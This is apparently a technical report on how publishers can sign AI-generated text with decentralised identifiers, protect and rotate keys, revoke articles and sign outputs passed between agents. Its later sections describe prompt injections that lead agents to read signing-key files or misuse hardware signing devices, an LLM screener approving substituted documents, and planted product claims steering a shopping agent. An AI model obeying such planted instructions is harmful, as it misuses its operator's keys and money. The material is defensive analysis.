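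This example also shows that a "decentralised" identifier can still depend on central authorities. Sporny and colleagues list the elimination of central authorities and single points of failure as a design goal. In their ideal case, no administrator can take an identifier away from its controller, but GitHub can take away did:web:ease112.github.io. Moving to a private domain would end the dependence on GitHub, but not on the domain's registrar, the registry above it or the certificate authorities. The DID standard allows people to build DIDs on centralised systems. The identifiers are decentralised only in the sense that no single body issues all of them.

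### Adding a verifiable history

The did:webvh method, short for "did:web + Verifiable History", keeps the website but replaces the single file with a signed log of every version. Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* gives the following procedure for creating an identifier:

1. The publisher writes the first log entry, which contains the DID document, the time and the public keys that may authorise updates. It puts the placeholder {SCID} wherever the identifier's own hash will go.
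2. Software canonicalises this entry with JCS and hashes it with SHA-256. The encoded result is 46 characters long and is called the self-certifying identifier, or SCID.
3. The software replaces the placeholders with the SCID, giving a DID of the form did:webvh:SCID:news.example.
4. It hashes the completed entry, signs it with an update key and publishes it in a file named did.jsonl.

Every later entry includes the previous entry's version in its hash. Leaving out a short prefix that identifies the hash function, the calculation is:

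```
SCID      = base58(SHA-256(entry 1 with placeholders))
version 1 = "1-" + base58(SHA-256(entry 1 with the SCID))
version n = "n-" + base58(SHA-256(entry n with version n−1))
```

The hashes do not cover the signatures. A resolver downloads the log, checks the hash, signature and date of every entry, and returns the latest DID document. It can also return the document that applied on an earlier date, which helps when checking old articles. However, the controller supplies those dates and could backdate an entry to any time after the previous entry's date.

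To change its keys, the publisher adds an entry signed with a key that the previous entry authorised. It can also commit to its next update keys by publishing their hashes, so that someone who steals the current update key can't replace it with their own.

If the publisher marks the DID as deactivated, resolvers must stop returning its document by default, and ordinary checks of everything ever signed under that DID will fail. To keep the last document available and prevent further changes, the publisher can instead empty the list of update keys without marking the DID as deactivated.

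If Egami and Hamasaki had used did:webvh on the same GitHub site, an intruder in the account would also need an update key to add a key, and the holder can store update keys elsewhere. The intruder could still delete the log or remove its most recent entries. A shortened log is still valid, so if the last entry had revoked a stolen key, removing that entry would make the stolen key valid again. A resolver that had saved the longer log would detect the change, but one looking up the DID for the first time wouldn't.

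An attacker with both the update keys and the website could rewrite everything after the first entry. The Decentralized Identity Foundation offers two optional defences. Witnesses are outside parties who sign each update, and the publisher can require, for example, signatures from two out of three. Watchers keep copies of the log that resolvers can compare with the live one. Witnesses help only if they are independent of the publisher, but the log identifies them by did:key, which doesn't show who they are.

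Ledger-based methods keep the history in a shared database, such as a blockchain, that many computers copy. The did:ethr method, for instance, uses the Ethereum blockchain. A hosting company can't quietly edit such a record, and anyone with a copy can see past changes. If only a few organisations run the ledger, they could still agree to rewrite it. Most verifiers don't keep a copy, so they rely on someone else's server to read the ledger. According to *The did:key Method v0.7*, heavyweight methods of this kind also tend to be expensive to set up and operate. A publisher that already has a website would gain little from using a ledger instead of did:webvh with independent witnesses.

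For most publishers, did:webvh on their own domain seems the best choice if the intended verifiers support it. The method is still new, and the specification's editors added network safety rules because all four implementations they reviewed lacked at least one basic protection.

To support older software, a publisher can offer a did:web identifier alongside its did:webvh one, but each credential has to name one of them as its issuer. If it names did:web:news.example, an intruder can replace the whole log with a new one, because that DID contains no hash for the log to match. Naming the did:webvh identifier prevents this, but verifiers that support only did:web then can't check the credential.

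### Why a DID names nobody

Anyone can create a did:key in a fraction of a second, and a free hosting account is enough for did:web. Neither requires proof of identity, and the credential's "name" field is only the issuer's own claim. For the sample credential, the best evidence linking did:web:ease112.github.io to Shusaku Egami is the published paper, which prints the DID beside the name and gives an email address at Egami's research institute. Someone who had only the credential wouldn't have this evidence.

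Sporny and colleagues explain part of the difficulty using Zooko's triangle, the observation that it is hard to make an identifier secure, decentralised and meaningful to people all at once. A did:key is globally unique without any registry, but nobody can remember or recognise it. A did:web is readable because a central system assigns domain names. A did:webvh contains both a random-looking SCID and a readable domain. People will naturally look at the domain, which could mislead them because anyone can make another did:webvh with the same domain and a different SCID.

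The readable part of an identifier can also be false. The did:webvh method lets a controller move an identifier to a new domain while keeping its history. A forger could create a log that starts at a famous newspaper's domain, without publishing it there, and then "move" it to a site the forger owns. The specification therefore requires resolvers to ignore earlier domains. It also warns against assuming that the owner of the current domain controls the DID. A DID document can list other identities, such as a company's website, under alsoKnownAs, but the controller can write anything there. Sporny and colleagues advise verifiers not to rely on these entries without a separate check.

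Even a correct link between a DID and a name can become outdated. Sporny and colleagues give the example of a sole trader who turns the business into a limited company and keeps using the same DID. The owner still considers it the same business, but the tax authority treats it as a different legal entity. Similarly, a publisher might use one DID for its chatbot's answers and later sign staff articles with it, or sell its domain along with the did:web identifier. Verifiers that rely on the name should therefore recheck it periodically.

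### Ways to add a real name

The simplest way to tie an issuer identifier to a real name is to link the DID to a domain that readers know. A did:web identifier does this automatically. For other DID methods, the DID document can name the domain, and the domain's website can publish a statement that names the DID and is signed with the DID's key. Verifiers need both, since anyone could put a famous domain in their own DID document. The link relies on DNS, certificates and readers knowing who owns the domain. It works well for a national newspaper's main website, but for ease112.github.io it establishes only the name of an account.

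An X.509 certificate can link a public key to a legal name that a certificate authority has checked. Many website certificates confirm only control of a domain, so the publisher needs one that names the organisation. In the European Union, the eIDAS regulation covers certificates for electronic signatures and for seals, the equivalent for organisations. Each member state publishes a list of trusted providers, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. The publisher can use the certificate's key to sign a statement that names its DID, or list the same key in its DID document. The name is then as reliable as the authority's checks. Content Credentials, an industry format for signed media files, also relies on X.509 certificates.

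A third option is a verifiable credential from an authority that readers already trust. *Recognized Entities v1.0* (Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a national business register that issues a credential linking an exporter's DID to its legal name and registration number. The register first confirms that the exporter controls the DID. Without this check, a company could attach its own name to somebody else's DID. The exporter then publishes the credential at an address given in its DID document, where any verifier can find it. The verifier has to rely on the register's checks and must already know the register's DID.

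The issuer name on AI-generated content should belong to a person or organisation, even if an agent wrote the text on its own. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that agents have no legal personhood and derive their identity from a human or an organisation. A model's name wouldn't work, because many unrelated organisations can run copies of the same model. If the issuer were "gpt-oss-20b", a reader with a complaint would have nobody to contact.

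### The Recognized Entities draft

A verifier may not know the business register, or may deal with publishers from fifty countries, each with its own register. *Recognized Entities* proposes a common format for lists of issuers. Each list is a verifiable credential, and anyone can publish one, including a government, a trade association or a single person. An entry gives an issuer's DID and can state which actions the list's publisher recognises the issuer for, such as issuing a certain kind of credential.

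Suppose a verifier receives an AI-generated article signed by did:web:news.example, which it doesn't know. Under the September 2026 draft, it can proceed as follows:

1. It checks whether did:web:news.example is among the issuers that its operator has chosen to accept.
2. If not, it looks in the credential's issuer section for a field called recognizedIn, which links to a list that includes the issuer. The list might come from a press council.
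3. It downloads the list, verifies the proof, confirms that the list is current and looks for did:web:news.example on it.
4. If the operator has chosen to accept the press council, the search succeeds. If not, the verifier follows any link from the press council to a higher list, and continues up to a fixed number of steps.

If the credential has no such link, the verifier can look in the issuer's DID document for an address where the issuer publishes its credentials.

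The search must end at a party that the operator chose in advance. A forger can invent a press council and an international federation that recognises it, and all their signatures will verify. The forgery fails only because no operator has chosen to accept either one. An earlier version of the proposal, *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (2026), warned that one fraudulent list, passed from person to person, could quickly mislead many verifiers. It advised verifiers not to treat someone else's acceptance of a list as evidence that the list is sound.

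The four steps confirm that the issuer is on the list, but not what it was recognised for, so a verifier could accept an AI-generated article from a company that the press council had recognised for something else. The search that starts from the DID document reports the purpose of that recognition separately, and a verifier should check the purpose whichever search it uses.

Another fault in the draft's first example list is that the issuer is did:web:learning-commission.example, but the proof points to a key belonging to did:web:accreditor.example. A verifier that checks the signature without checking that the key belongs to the issuer could accept a list forged in any authority's name.

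The format is not ready for publishers to depend on. W3C labelled the first official draft, published in May, "not fit for production deployment", and the September draft has the same warning. W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026) records a review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which closed on 17 November as "satisfied with concerns". The reviewers found the draft unclear about whether recognition means that an organisation is genuine or that it may perform a particular action. The difference is important to readers of AI-generated text because a registered company isn't necessarily a reliable publisher. Sporny agreed to clarify the point before the draft became a Candidate Recommendation, which the working group planned for early December.

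### Open issuance or admission lists

One argument for letting anyone sign is that a list might exclude people such as independent writers, researchers without an institution and critics of a government. Jeyakumar and colleagues include this among the threats to their own design. The first organisation to publish a popular list could refuse its competitors, or someone could force it to remove a legitimate publisher. A list also makes its members easier to identify and target. Open issuance avoids these problems, and a DID can be useful without a name. A reader who has followed the same identifier for years can judge its record and tell whether a new article comes from the same source, as long as the key remains secure.

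One argument for lists is that new identifiers cost almost nothing. A company that publishes thousands of poor AI-generated articles can sign each one with a different DID, so blocking the DIDs with a bad record achieves little. Getting a second legal identity through a careful business register is much harder. Software that processes articles from thousands of publishers also can't investigate each one, so it needs an automatic way to decide which to accept. The quality of the list then matters a great deal. Jeyakumar and colleagues' sample lists are valid for five or ten years, and a verifier that relied on an old copy could keep accepting a publisher long after it was removed.

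These approaches are compatible, because anyone could be free to sign while each verifier decides which lists to use. The draft combines them this way, on the expectation that there will be many competing lists. But most people will probably use whatever list comes with their software, as they already do with the certificate authorities that browser makers approve. The companies that choose the default lists would then have the power to exclude publishers. Showing readers which list a publisher is on, and letting them add other lists, would limit that power, but the draft leaves both decisions to developers.

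## Protecting, replacing and revoking signing keys

If someone else obtains a publisher's private key, they can sign text in the publisher's name and every check will succeed, however carefully the publisher chose its DID. The damage depends mostly on where the publisher kept the key, how often it replaced the key, and whether a third party recorded when it signed texts.

### Generating the key

An Ed25519 private key is 32 random bytes, and it is secure only if nobody can guess them. Software normally gets the bytes from the operating system's random number generator. If those bytes are predictable, the key still produces signatures that verify, so the publisher may not notice.

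In October 2026 researchers found that eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority that the major web browsers trusted, were easy to work out. Six were for website certificates and two were for software signing (Kumar, 2026, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*). One key was the number four instead of a random 384-bit number (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). Anyone could calculate the public key for the number four, see that it matched eMudhra's and issue a certificate for any website.

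According to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), eMudhra blamed a script error that created weak keys alongside the intended ones, and it found no evidence of misuse. Browser makers blocked the certificates anyway, and the company left the global market for website certificates.

A publisher should generate keys with an established library or a key management service. It should never reuse a key from a tutorial or specification, because the private key is usually published there too.

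### Storing the key and letting software use it

A service that signs every chatbot reply can't wait for an employee to unlock the key, so its software needs to be able to sign at any hour. The main storage options are:

| | File on the server | Cloud key service | Hardware security module |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does signing work? | The program reads the key and signs | The program sends the data to a provider, which signs it | The program sends the data to a tamper-resistant device, which signs it |
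| What can an intruder on the server do? | Copy the key | Request signatures | Request signatures |
| What can the intruder do after losing access? | Sign anything, indefinitely | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Main drawback | Copies spread to backups and code repositories | The publisher depends on the provider | Cost, and a limited choice of algorithms |

A cloud key service is probably the best choice for most publishers, since it keeps the key out of reach at little cost. But neither a cloud service nor a hardware module can verify that a request is legitimate. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept its keys in hardware modules. In July 2011 an intruder who had taken over its servers used the modules to sign more than 500 false certificates, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by September. Someone used one of the certificates, issued for Google, to spy on people in Iran.

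Both options also help after a break-in. The service or module can log every request, so the publisher can compare the log with its own archive and list the forgeries. The publisher cannot make such a list if an intruder copied a key file.

Even if an AI agent's model never holds the signing key, as in Liu and Yu's design, it may be able to run commands on the server where the key is stored. A prompt injection might then get the model to read the key file or call the signing program directly. The signing program should therefore run under a separate account, preferably on another machine, and accept requests only from the runtime.

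Sporny and colleagues advise against using one key for several purposes. For a publisher, this means the key on the signing server shouldn't also authorise changes to the DID document. Otherwise an intruder on that server could add keys and remove the publisher's.

### Replacing a key without breaking old articles

Suppose that news.example replaces key-1 with key-2 at the end of the year by deleting key-1 from its DID document and adding key-2. A verifier that then checks an article from the previous June will not find key-1 and will reject the article. The article is genuine and nobody has stolen anything, but to a reader the failure looks the same as a forgery.

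A safer procedure is:

1. Generate key-2 and add it to the DID document, including the assertionMethod list.
2. Wait until verifiers have had time to replace their saved copies of the document, then start signing with key-2.
3. Destroy the private half of key-1, including all backups.
4. Leave the public half of key-1 in the document and in assertionMethod, so that old articles still verify.

W3C's format for key entries has an optional "revoked" date, which a publisher can use to mark when a key went out of use:

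```json
{
  "id": "did:web:news.example#key-1",
  "type": "Multikey",
  "controller": "did:web:news.example",
  "publicKeyMultibase": "z6MkmM42vxfqZQsv4ehtTjFFxQ4sQKS2w6WR7emozFAn5cxu",
  "revoked": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

A verifier can then accept articles dated before the end of 2026 and reject later ones. Some verifiers may reject everything signed with a key that has this field, so it's safer to leave the field out for an ordinary replacement. If the DID method keeps old versions of the document, a verifier can also look up the version that applied on the article's date. Sporny and colleagues explain that the method must support lookups by version or time for this, and must report when each version took effect and when the next one replaced it.

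Destroying the old private key matters because attackers can still use keys that their owners have forgotten. In February 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's keys for signing software and published them. The certificates for both had expired, one in 2014, but within days other people were signing malware with the keys because Windows still accepted some drivers with old signatures.

Frequent replacement also limits how far back a thief can date a forgery. If a publisher uses a new key every month and its DID history records when each key first appeared, a thief with the March key can't pass off a forgery as a February article. Ten years of monthly keys would add 120 entries to the DID document, or roughly 25 kilobytes, which is manageable.

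Losing a signing key is much less serious than having it stolen, because old articles still verify and the publisher can add a new key. It may be better not to back up signing keys, since every backup is another copy to steal. But the keys or passwords that control the DID document need an offline backup, because without them the publisher can't add a new signing key. With did:key, the signing key is also the controlling key, so losing it means creating a new identifier.

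### Why nobody can see a theft in the signature

In 2023 a hacking group that US officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens, which are short signed messages that prove someone has logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. The company had stopped replacing such keys after a manual replacement caused a major outage.

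Microsoft's systems accepted the forged tokens because their signatures were valid and a separate flaw allowed a key meant for consumer accounts to sign tokens for business accounts. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because its own logs showed unusual mailbox access. Microsoft never established how the group had obtained the key.

A signature check uses only the public key, the data and the signature, so it can't show who ran the signing program. With Ed25519, a thief who has copied the publisher's key produces the same signature as the publisher for the same data. The rightful owner may still be able to prove control of the key while the thief uses the copy. Sporny and colleagues therefore state that cryptography alone can't reveal whether someone has compromised a key, and they recommend treating proof of control as only one factor in high-stakes decisions.

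A publisher is most likely to discover a key theft from something other than the signature, as the State Department did. A reader might complain about an article the publisher never wrote, or the key service's log might show more signatures than the runtime requested.

### The forged article dated February

The publisher can revoke the key once it knows about the theft, but this leaves a difficult question about everything already signed. Take the following sequence of events:

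| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The publisher signs a genuine article |
| 10 March | An intruder copies the private key |
| 20 April | The intruder signs a forged article and enters 12 February as the signing time |
| 5 May | The publisher discovers the theft and revokes the key |

In June a verifier receives both articles. Both have valid signatures and dates from before the theft. The signing time comes from the proof's "created" field, where the signer can enter any time. The field is also optional, and some of the sample credentials in DIDs v1.1 omit it. The table gives the results of four rules the verifier might apply.

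| Rule | Genuine article | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything signed with the revoked key | Rejects | Rejects |
| Accept articles dated before the revocation on 5 May | Accepts | Accepts |
| Accept articles dated before the theft on 10 March | Accepts | Accepts |
| Accept articles that an outside party recorded before 10 March | Accepts, if a record exists | Rejects |

The first rule protects readers but rejects everything the publisher ever signed with that key. The next two accept the forgery, so they are useful only when a key has gone out of use without being stolen. A DID method with a reliable history doesn't solve the problem either, because the verifier would request the DID document that applied on 12 February, the date in the forgery, when the key was still in good standing.

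Attackers have used false signing dates to get malware accepted by Windows. In July 2023 Talos, Cisco's security research group, described two free tools that backdate the signatures on Windows drivers. Windows accepted some drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Attackers signed new malware with leaked keys for expired certificates from before that date, and used the tools to backdate the signatures to when the certificates were still valid. Microsoft then blocked the certificates.

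### Timestamps and public logs

Only the last rule separates the two articles, and it needs a date that neither the publisher nor the thief controls. A timestamp authority can supply one:

1. After signing, the publisher hashes the whole credential, including the proof, and sends the hash to the authority.
2. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result.
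3. The publisher keeps this timestamp with the credential. A verifier later checks the authority's signature and compares the hash.

The authority never sees the article. The hash should include the proof, because a timestamp on the text alone would show that the text existed by then but not that anyone had signed it.

In the example, the January article would have a timestamp from 15 January. The thief could get a timestamp for the forgery too, but it would be from 20 April or later. The publisher would still have to re-sign genuine articles from 10 March to 5 May with a new key, because their timestamps fall in the same period as the thief's. If the publisher doesn't know the date of the theft, as Microsoft didn't, it has to choose an early cut-off and re-sign more of its archive.

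Getting a timestamp for every chatbot reply would be slow and expensive, but a service can use one timestamp to cover many replies. It arranges their hashes in a tree, in which each hash combines the two below it, and sends only the top hash to the timestamping authority. Showing that one of a million replies belongs to the tree takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A public log can help to detect key theft as well as prove dates. Anyone can copy the log, and its operator can't change or remove entries without getting caught. Certificate authorities already log website certificates this way, and the main browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. If verifiers also rejected unlogged AI articles, a thief would have to put each forgery in the log, where the publisher could spot it. W3C's credential standards don't require verifiers to do this, so a publisher can use a log to date its own articles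 but can't force forgers to use it.

A timestamp's reliability depends on the authority's honesty and the security of its key. If the authority's signature algorithm becomes unsafe, someone could forge old timestamps. The usual solution is to get a new timestamp, covering both the article and the old timestamp, from an authority that uses a stronger algorithm. The new timestamp must be issued before anyone can break the old algorithm.

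### Withdrawing one article

Sometimes the key is safe but an article isn't, for example because the model invented a quotation. Revoking the key would affect every article signed with it. The publisher can instead revoke the single credential using a Bitstring Status List, one of the W3C Recommendations from 2025. The credential needs an entry like this one, adapted from an example by Smith, Longley and Sporny (2026), in *Verifiable Credential Forgery Defense v1.0*:

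```json
"credentialStatus": {
  "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
  "statusPurpose": "revocation",
  "statusListIndex": "94567",
  "statusListCredential": "https://news.example/status/1"
}
```

The verifier downloads the list from the address given, checks the list's own signature and reads the bit at position 94,567. A 0 means the credential is still in force, and a 1 means the publisher has revoked it. A list has at least 131,072 bits, or 16 KiB before compression, so that the publisher can't tell from a download which credential someone is checking. The publisher has to add the list entry to a credential before signing it, so it needs to set up the list before it issues any credential it may later have to revoke.

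Status lists do little to stop someone who has stolen a signing key. The publisher can revoke only credentials it knows about, and a forger can leave out the status entry or copy the number of a genuine article that is still in force. If the stolen key also signs the status list, a thief with access to the website could revoke genuine articles or reinstate withdrawn ones.

### Forgery Defense

Smith and colleagues' draft, which W3C published on 24 August 2026, takes the opposite approach. The issuer publishes a list of what it really signed, and a verifier rejects anything that isn't on it. The list doesn't contain the credentials themselves. It has a short value for each one, called a witness, which depends on the credential's hash and on a random seed:

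```
witness = first 128 bits of SHA-256(seed ‖ credential hash)
```

The issuer creates the list as follows:

1. It generates a new random 16-byte seed.
2. It calculates the witness for each credential and writes it at that credential's position in the list.
3. It fills the unused positions with values that look the same as real witnesses.
4. It puts the seed and the list in a new credential and signs this with a different key, preferably a quantum-resistant one.

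To check an article, a verifier does the following:

1. It downloads the list and checks the signature on it.
2. It finds the article's position, which the article's credential normally gives, and reads the 128 bits there.
3. It hashes the article's credential, combines the result with the seed and calculates the witness.
4. It accepts the article only if the two witnesses match.

For position 94,567, the witness begins 1,513,056 bytes into the list, because each of the 94,566 witnesses before it takes up 16 bytes. The draft requires at least 131,072 positions, so a list with 128-bit witnesses takes up:

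```
131,072 × 128 bits = 16,777,216 bits = 2,097,152 bytes = 2 MiB
```

That is 128 times the size of the smallest status list. Compression won't help because the witnesses look random, and encoding the list as text increases its size to about 2.7 MiB. Smith and colleagues recommend sending it in a binary format and having verifiers keep a copy.

If witnesses are 128 bits long, a forged credential has a 2^−128 chance (about 2.9 × 10^−39) of accidentally matching the witness at its position. The draft allows witnesses as short as 32 bits, which seems much too short. The seed is public, so a forger could make small changes to an article and test each version privately. With 32 bits, a match would take around 4.3 billion attempts, which is easy for an ordinary computer. The draft recommends a minimum of 64 bits for valuable credentials in one place and 128 bits in general in another, and publishers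 should use 128.

In the earlier example, this method accepts the January article and rejects the forgery, because only the January article has a witness. The date in the forgery makes no difference. Genuine articles from March and April also pass, which timestamps couldn't achieve. W3C's *First Public Working Draft* announcement describes the purpose as protecting credentials that an issuer can't feasibly reissue. Articles that other websites have copied fit this description well.

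The list only works if the thief can't reach the list's key and the publisher has accurate records of what it signed. If an intruder got the runtime to sign a forgery, the publisher's software would probably add the forgery to the list. The example list in the draft has a key named "pq-key-1", short for post-quantum, but the cryptosuite shown is eddsa-rdfc-2022, so a developer who copied it would be using Ed25519, which is not post-quantum.

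Verifiers also have to know that a publisher uses such a list. Otherwise a forger can omit the reference to the list from the credential, and a verifier that checks only the references it finds will accept the forgery. Verifiers therefore have to require a witness for every article from that publisher.

The issuer must choose a new seed whenever it updates the list, which changes every witness on it. A newspaper that signs 100 articles a day could use one list for about three and a half years, recalculating it at each update. A chatbot that gives a million replies a day would fill more than seven lists in that day, so the method suits articles better than chatbot replies.

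The draft has indexing errors that developers should watch for. Its algorithm for creating the list indexes credentials from 0 but calculates each witness's position as if the index started at 1, so the first witness would go before the start of the list. Reusing positions from a status list causes a similar problem, because status lists start at 0 and the witness check rejects 0.

### When the publisher disowns its own article

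Forgery Defense also gives a dishonest issuer a way to deny what it signed. Suppose a company's chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, and the person keeps the signed reply. The company can publish a new list with a different value at the reply's position. The reply's signature is still valid, but the witness no longer matches, so verifiers will treat the reply as a forgery. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism alone can't prevent this, because every version of the list has a valid signature from the issuer.

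The new seed makes this hard to notice because all the witnesses change in every update, so comparing two lists doesn't show which credential the issuer removed. Only someone who has the reply can check it against both lists.

Smith and colleagues advise anyone who may need the evidence later to save the list they relied on. A saved list with a matching witness proves that the issuer once vouched for the reply. But someone has to save the list before the company changes it, and few people who ask a chatbot a question will think to download a 2 MiB file, so independent archives or public logs would be better.

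Even without Forgery Defense, a publisher can disown articles by claiming that someone stole its key, and it could leak the key on purpose to make the claim believable. A timestamp from well before the supposed theft is good evidence against such a claim. A reader can get a reply timestamped without the publisher's help, which makes the signed record more useful in a dispute.

### Ed25519 and P-256 after the December 2026 findings

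A hardware module can't protect a private key from an attacker who can calculate it from the public key. Until recently, the main concern was that quantum computers would make this calculation possible in the 2030s. CADE noted in June that some deadlines for replacing vulnerable algorithms begin in 2029. The problem became more urgent in December 2026.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms. The companies described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and said that they don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to replace the vulnerable algorithms in their own systems by mid-2027, instead of several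 years from now.

The best evidence about which algorithms are affected is advice that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had published three days earlier. It told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and for EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because the NSA recommended P-384 and long RSA keys before the discovery and would probably have listed them anyway.

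A day later, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026) pointed out that Chrome will still accept 2048-bit RSA keys in the same role, although experts had considered them weaker than P-256. P-256 therefore probably has a new weakness. The evidence against Ed25519 is less direct, but Ed25519 uses a curve of about the same size, so publishers should assume it has the same problem until someone shows otherwise.

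Nobody has said publicly how serious the weakness is. Cook (2026), in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, reported rumours that a curve of n bits gives n/3 bits of security instead of n/2. If so, forging an Ed25519 signature would take about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, which might be possible for a government but not for an ordinary criminal. P-384 would still provide 128 bits of security. The rumours would fit the official advice, but they are unconfirmed.

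For a publisher, the consequences are:

- *New articles:* eddsa-rdfc-2022 is no longer a good default. The ecdsa-rdfc-2019 and ecdsa-jcs-2019 suites also work with P-384 keys, which are a reasonable temporary choice. A quantum-resistant proof can go alongside.
- *Old articles:* The publisher should get timestamps for everything it has signed with Ed25519 or P-256 now, from an authority that uses neither. Once forgery becomes practical, an undated signature from one of these keys will prove very little.
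- *Old public keys:* Leaving a retired key in the DID document is safe only while nobody can calculate its private half. After that, verifiers should accept it only for articles with earlier timestamps.

Older hardware makes the change harder. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware is still safer than a strong one in a file, but nobody outside a small group knows what breaking P-256 costs.

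### Quantum-resistant signatures

It now looks as though publishers will soon need W3C's quantum-resistant cryptosuites. A community group led by D'Intino, Abramson and colleagues finished *Quantum-Safe Cryptosuites v0.3* in April 2026, and W3C's first official draft followed in June. The suites offer four signature algorithms, most of which produce much larger signatures than Ed25519. The table combines sizes from W3C's draft with those from the algorithms' specifications.

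| Algorithm | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, for comparison | 64 | 32 | Elliptic curves |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 1,312 | Lattices |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 7,856 | 32 | Hash functions |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 897 | Lattices |
| SQIsign-I | 148 | 65 | Maps between elliptic curves |

An SLH-DSA signature takes up more than 10,000 characters once encoded as text, which is longer than many news articles. The added size hardly matters for an article with photographs. A service that signs a million short replies a day would generate about 2.4 gigabytes of ML-DSA signatures, compared with 64 megabytes for Ed25519. A did:key containing an ML-DSA public key would be roughly 1,800 characters long.

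ML-DSA is the best general choice. NIST standardised it in 2024, and Valsorda recommends moving to it as soon as possible. SLH-DSA is slower and larger, but its security depends only on hash functions, so it suits things that a publisher signs rarely and needs to trust for decades, such as a Forgery Defense list. SQIsign has small signatures, but it is much newer and has had less scrutiny. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about new schemes. It describes how the company's researchers used an AI model in July to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another recent post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK, and W3C's draft doesn't include it.

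## Signing outputs that pass through several AI agents

When one organisation generates and signs a text, an investigator has only one signer to consider, but a task can pass between agents run by different organisations. Suppose an agent at news.example asks an agent at research.example to summarise a court case, and the summary contains an invented ruling. The investigator needs to know which organisation released the summary and whether news.example asked for it.

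### Permission to act and evidence of an output

Many proposals for agent credentials deal mainly with permission. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a signed token that a person's system issues before the work starts. In one example, the token lets an agent search and send email, with a budget of $5. The agent then delegates the research to another agent and adds a signed block that allows only searching, with a budget of $1. A verifier rejects any block that widens an earlier permission. *Mandato* (2026) extends this rule to human oversight, so an agent that needs a person's confirmation can't pass the task to one that doesn't.

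| | Permission credential | Output signature |
|---|---|---|
| When does someone sign it? | Before the agent acts | After the output exists |
| Who signs it? | Whoever delegates the task | Whoever releases the output |
| What does it show? | The agent may search and spend up to $1 | The signer released these exact bytes |
| What does it leave open? | What the agent did | Whether the agent had permission |

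A valid permission also doesn't show that the agent did what its user wanted. AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, uses W3C credentials called mandates. Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, describes them as capturing what a user has authorised. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added one factual claim to a merchant's product description. The shopping agent then chose a more expensive product in 73.3% of attempts on a Gemini model, and the purchase still passed every protocol check.

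### Who should hold the key

An agent that can use a signing key can be tricked into misusing it by instructions planted in the untrusted text it reads. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested agents that could ask a hardware device to sign but couldn't copy its key. On the three models that followed planted instructions at all, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials. With a full set of checks between the agent and the device, no attacks succeeded.

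The most reliable of these checks compares the document with a hash that the operator registered before the agent started. This works for an existing contract, but nobody can hash new text before the model writes it, so the system has to ask a person. Sambrook and Sovio also had a language model screen the requests, and it approved a substitute document with a plausible file name in all 60 trials.

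A person could instead hold the key and approve every output. That is practical for a newspaper whose editors already read each article, but not for a chatbot that sends a million replies a day.

For automated outputs, the deployer runtime is usually the best place for the key. The model can't fill in the signed fields or get the runtime to sign anything except the output the runtime releases. The runtime will also sign text that an attacker steered the model into writing, but the signature means only that the organisation released the text. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes the same separation between model and key for searches and other tool calls, so that a model can't invent a receipt for a search that never happened. But those receipts use the same secret key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check one can also forge one.

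A runtime's signature is weak evidence if the operator is dishonest, because the operator can sign false records or leave records out. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt for what it received. The agent's operator can't forge the receipt without the service's key. But an agent that calls no outside service leaves no receipts, and Figuera reports that no services have adopted the scheme. Figuera also describes Agent Receipts, an existing specification that uses W3C credentials but has the agent's own platform sign them, so it depends on an honest operator.

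### The signed output record

Liu and Yu place the key with the runtime. For each output, it signs a record with these main fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Deployer, system and instance identifiers | State which organisation and which running agent released the output |
| Creation and expiry times | Limit how long the record is valid |
| SHA-256 hash of the output | Ties the record to the exact bytes |
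| Nonce, a random 128-bit number | Lets a verifier recognise a record it has already accepted |
| Parent reference and depth | Show who delegated the task and how many records the chain should contain |
| Chain proof | Holds the evidence for the delegation |
| Scope label | States whether the record covers a session, a turn, a tool call or a group of tokens |

A verifier checks an output as follows:

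1. It finds the deployer in its own list of accepted public keys.
2. It confirms that the record names that key and that nobody has revoked it.
3. It checks the signature and the validity dates.
4. It hashes the bytes it received and compares the result with the record.
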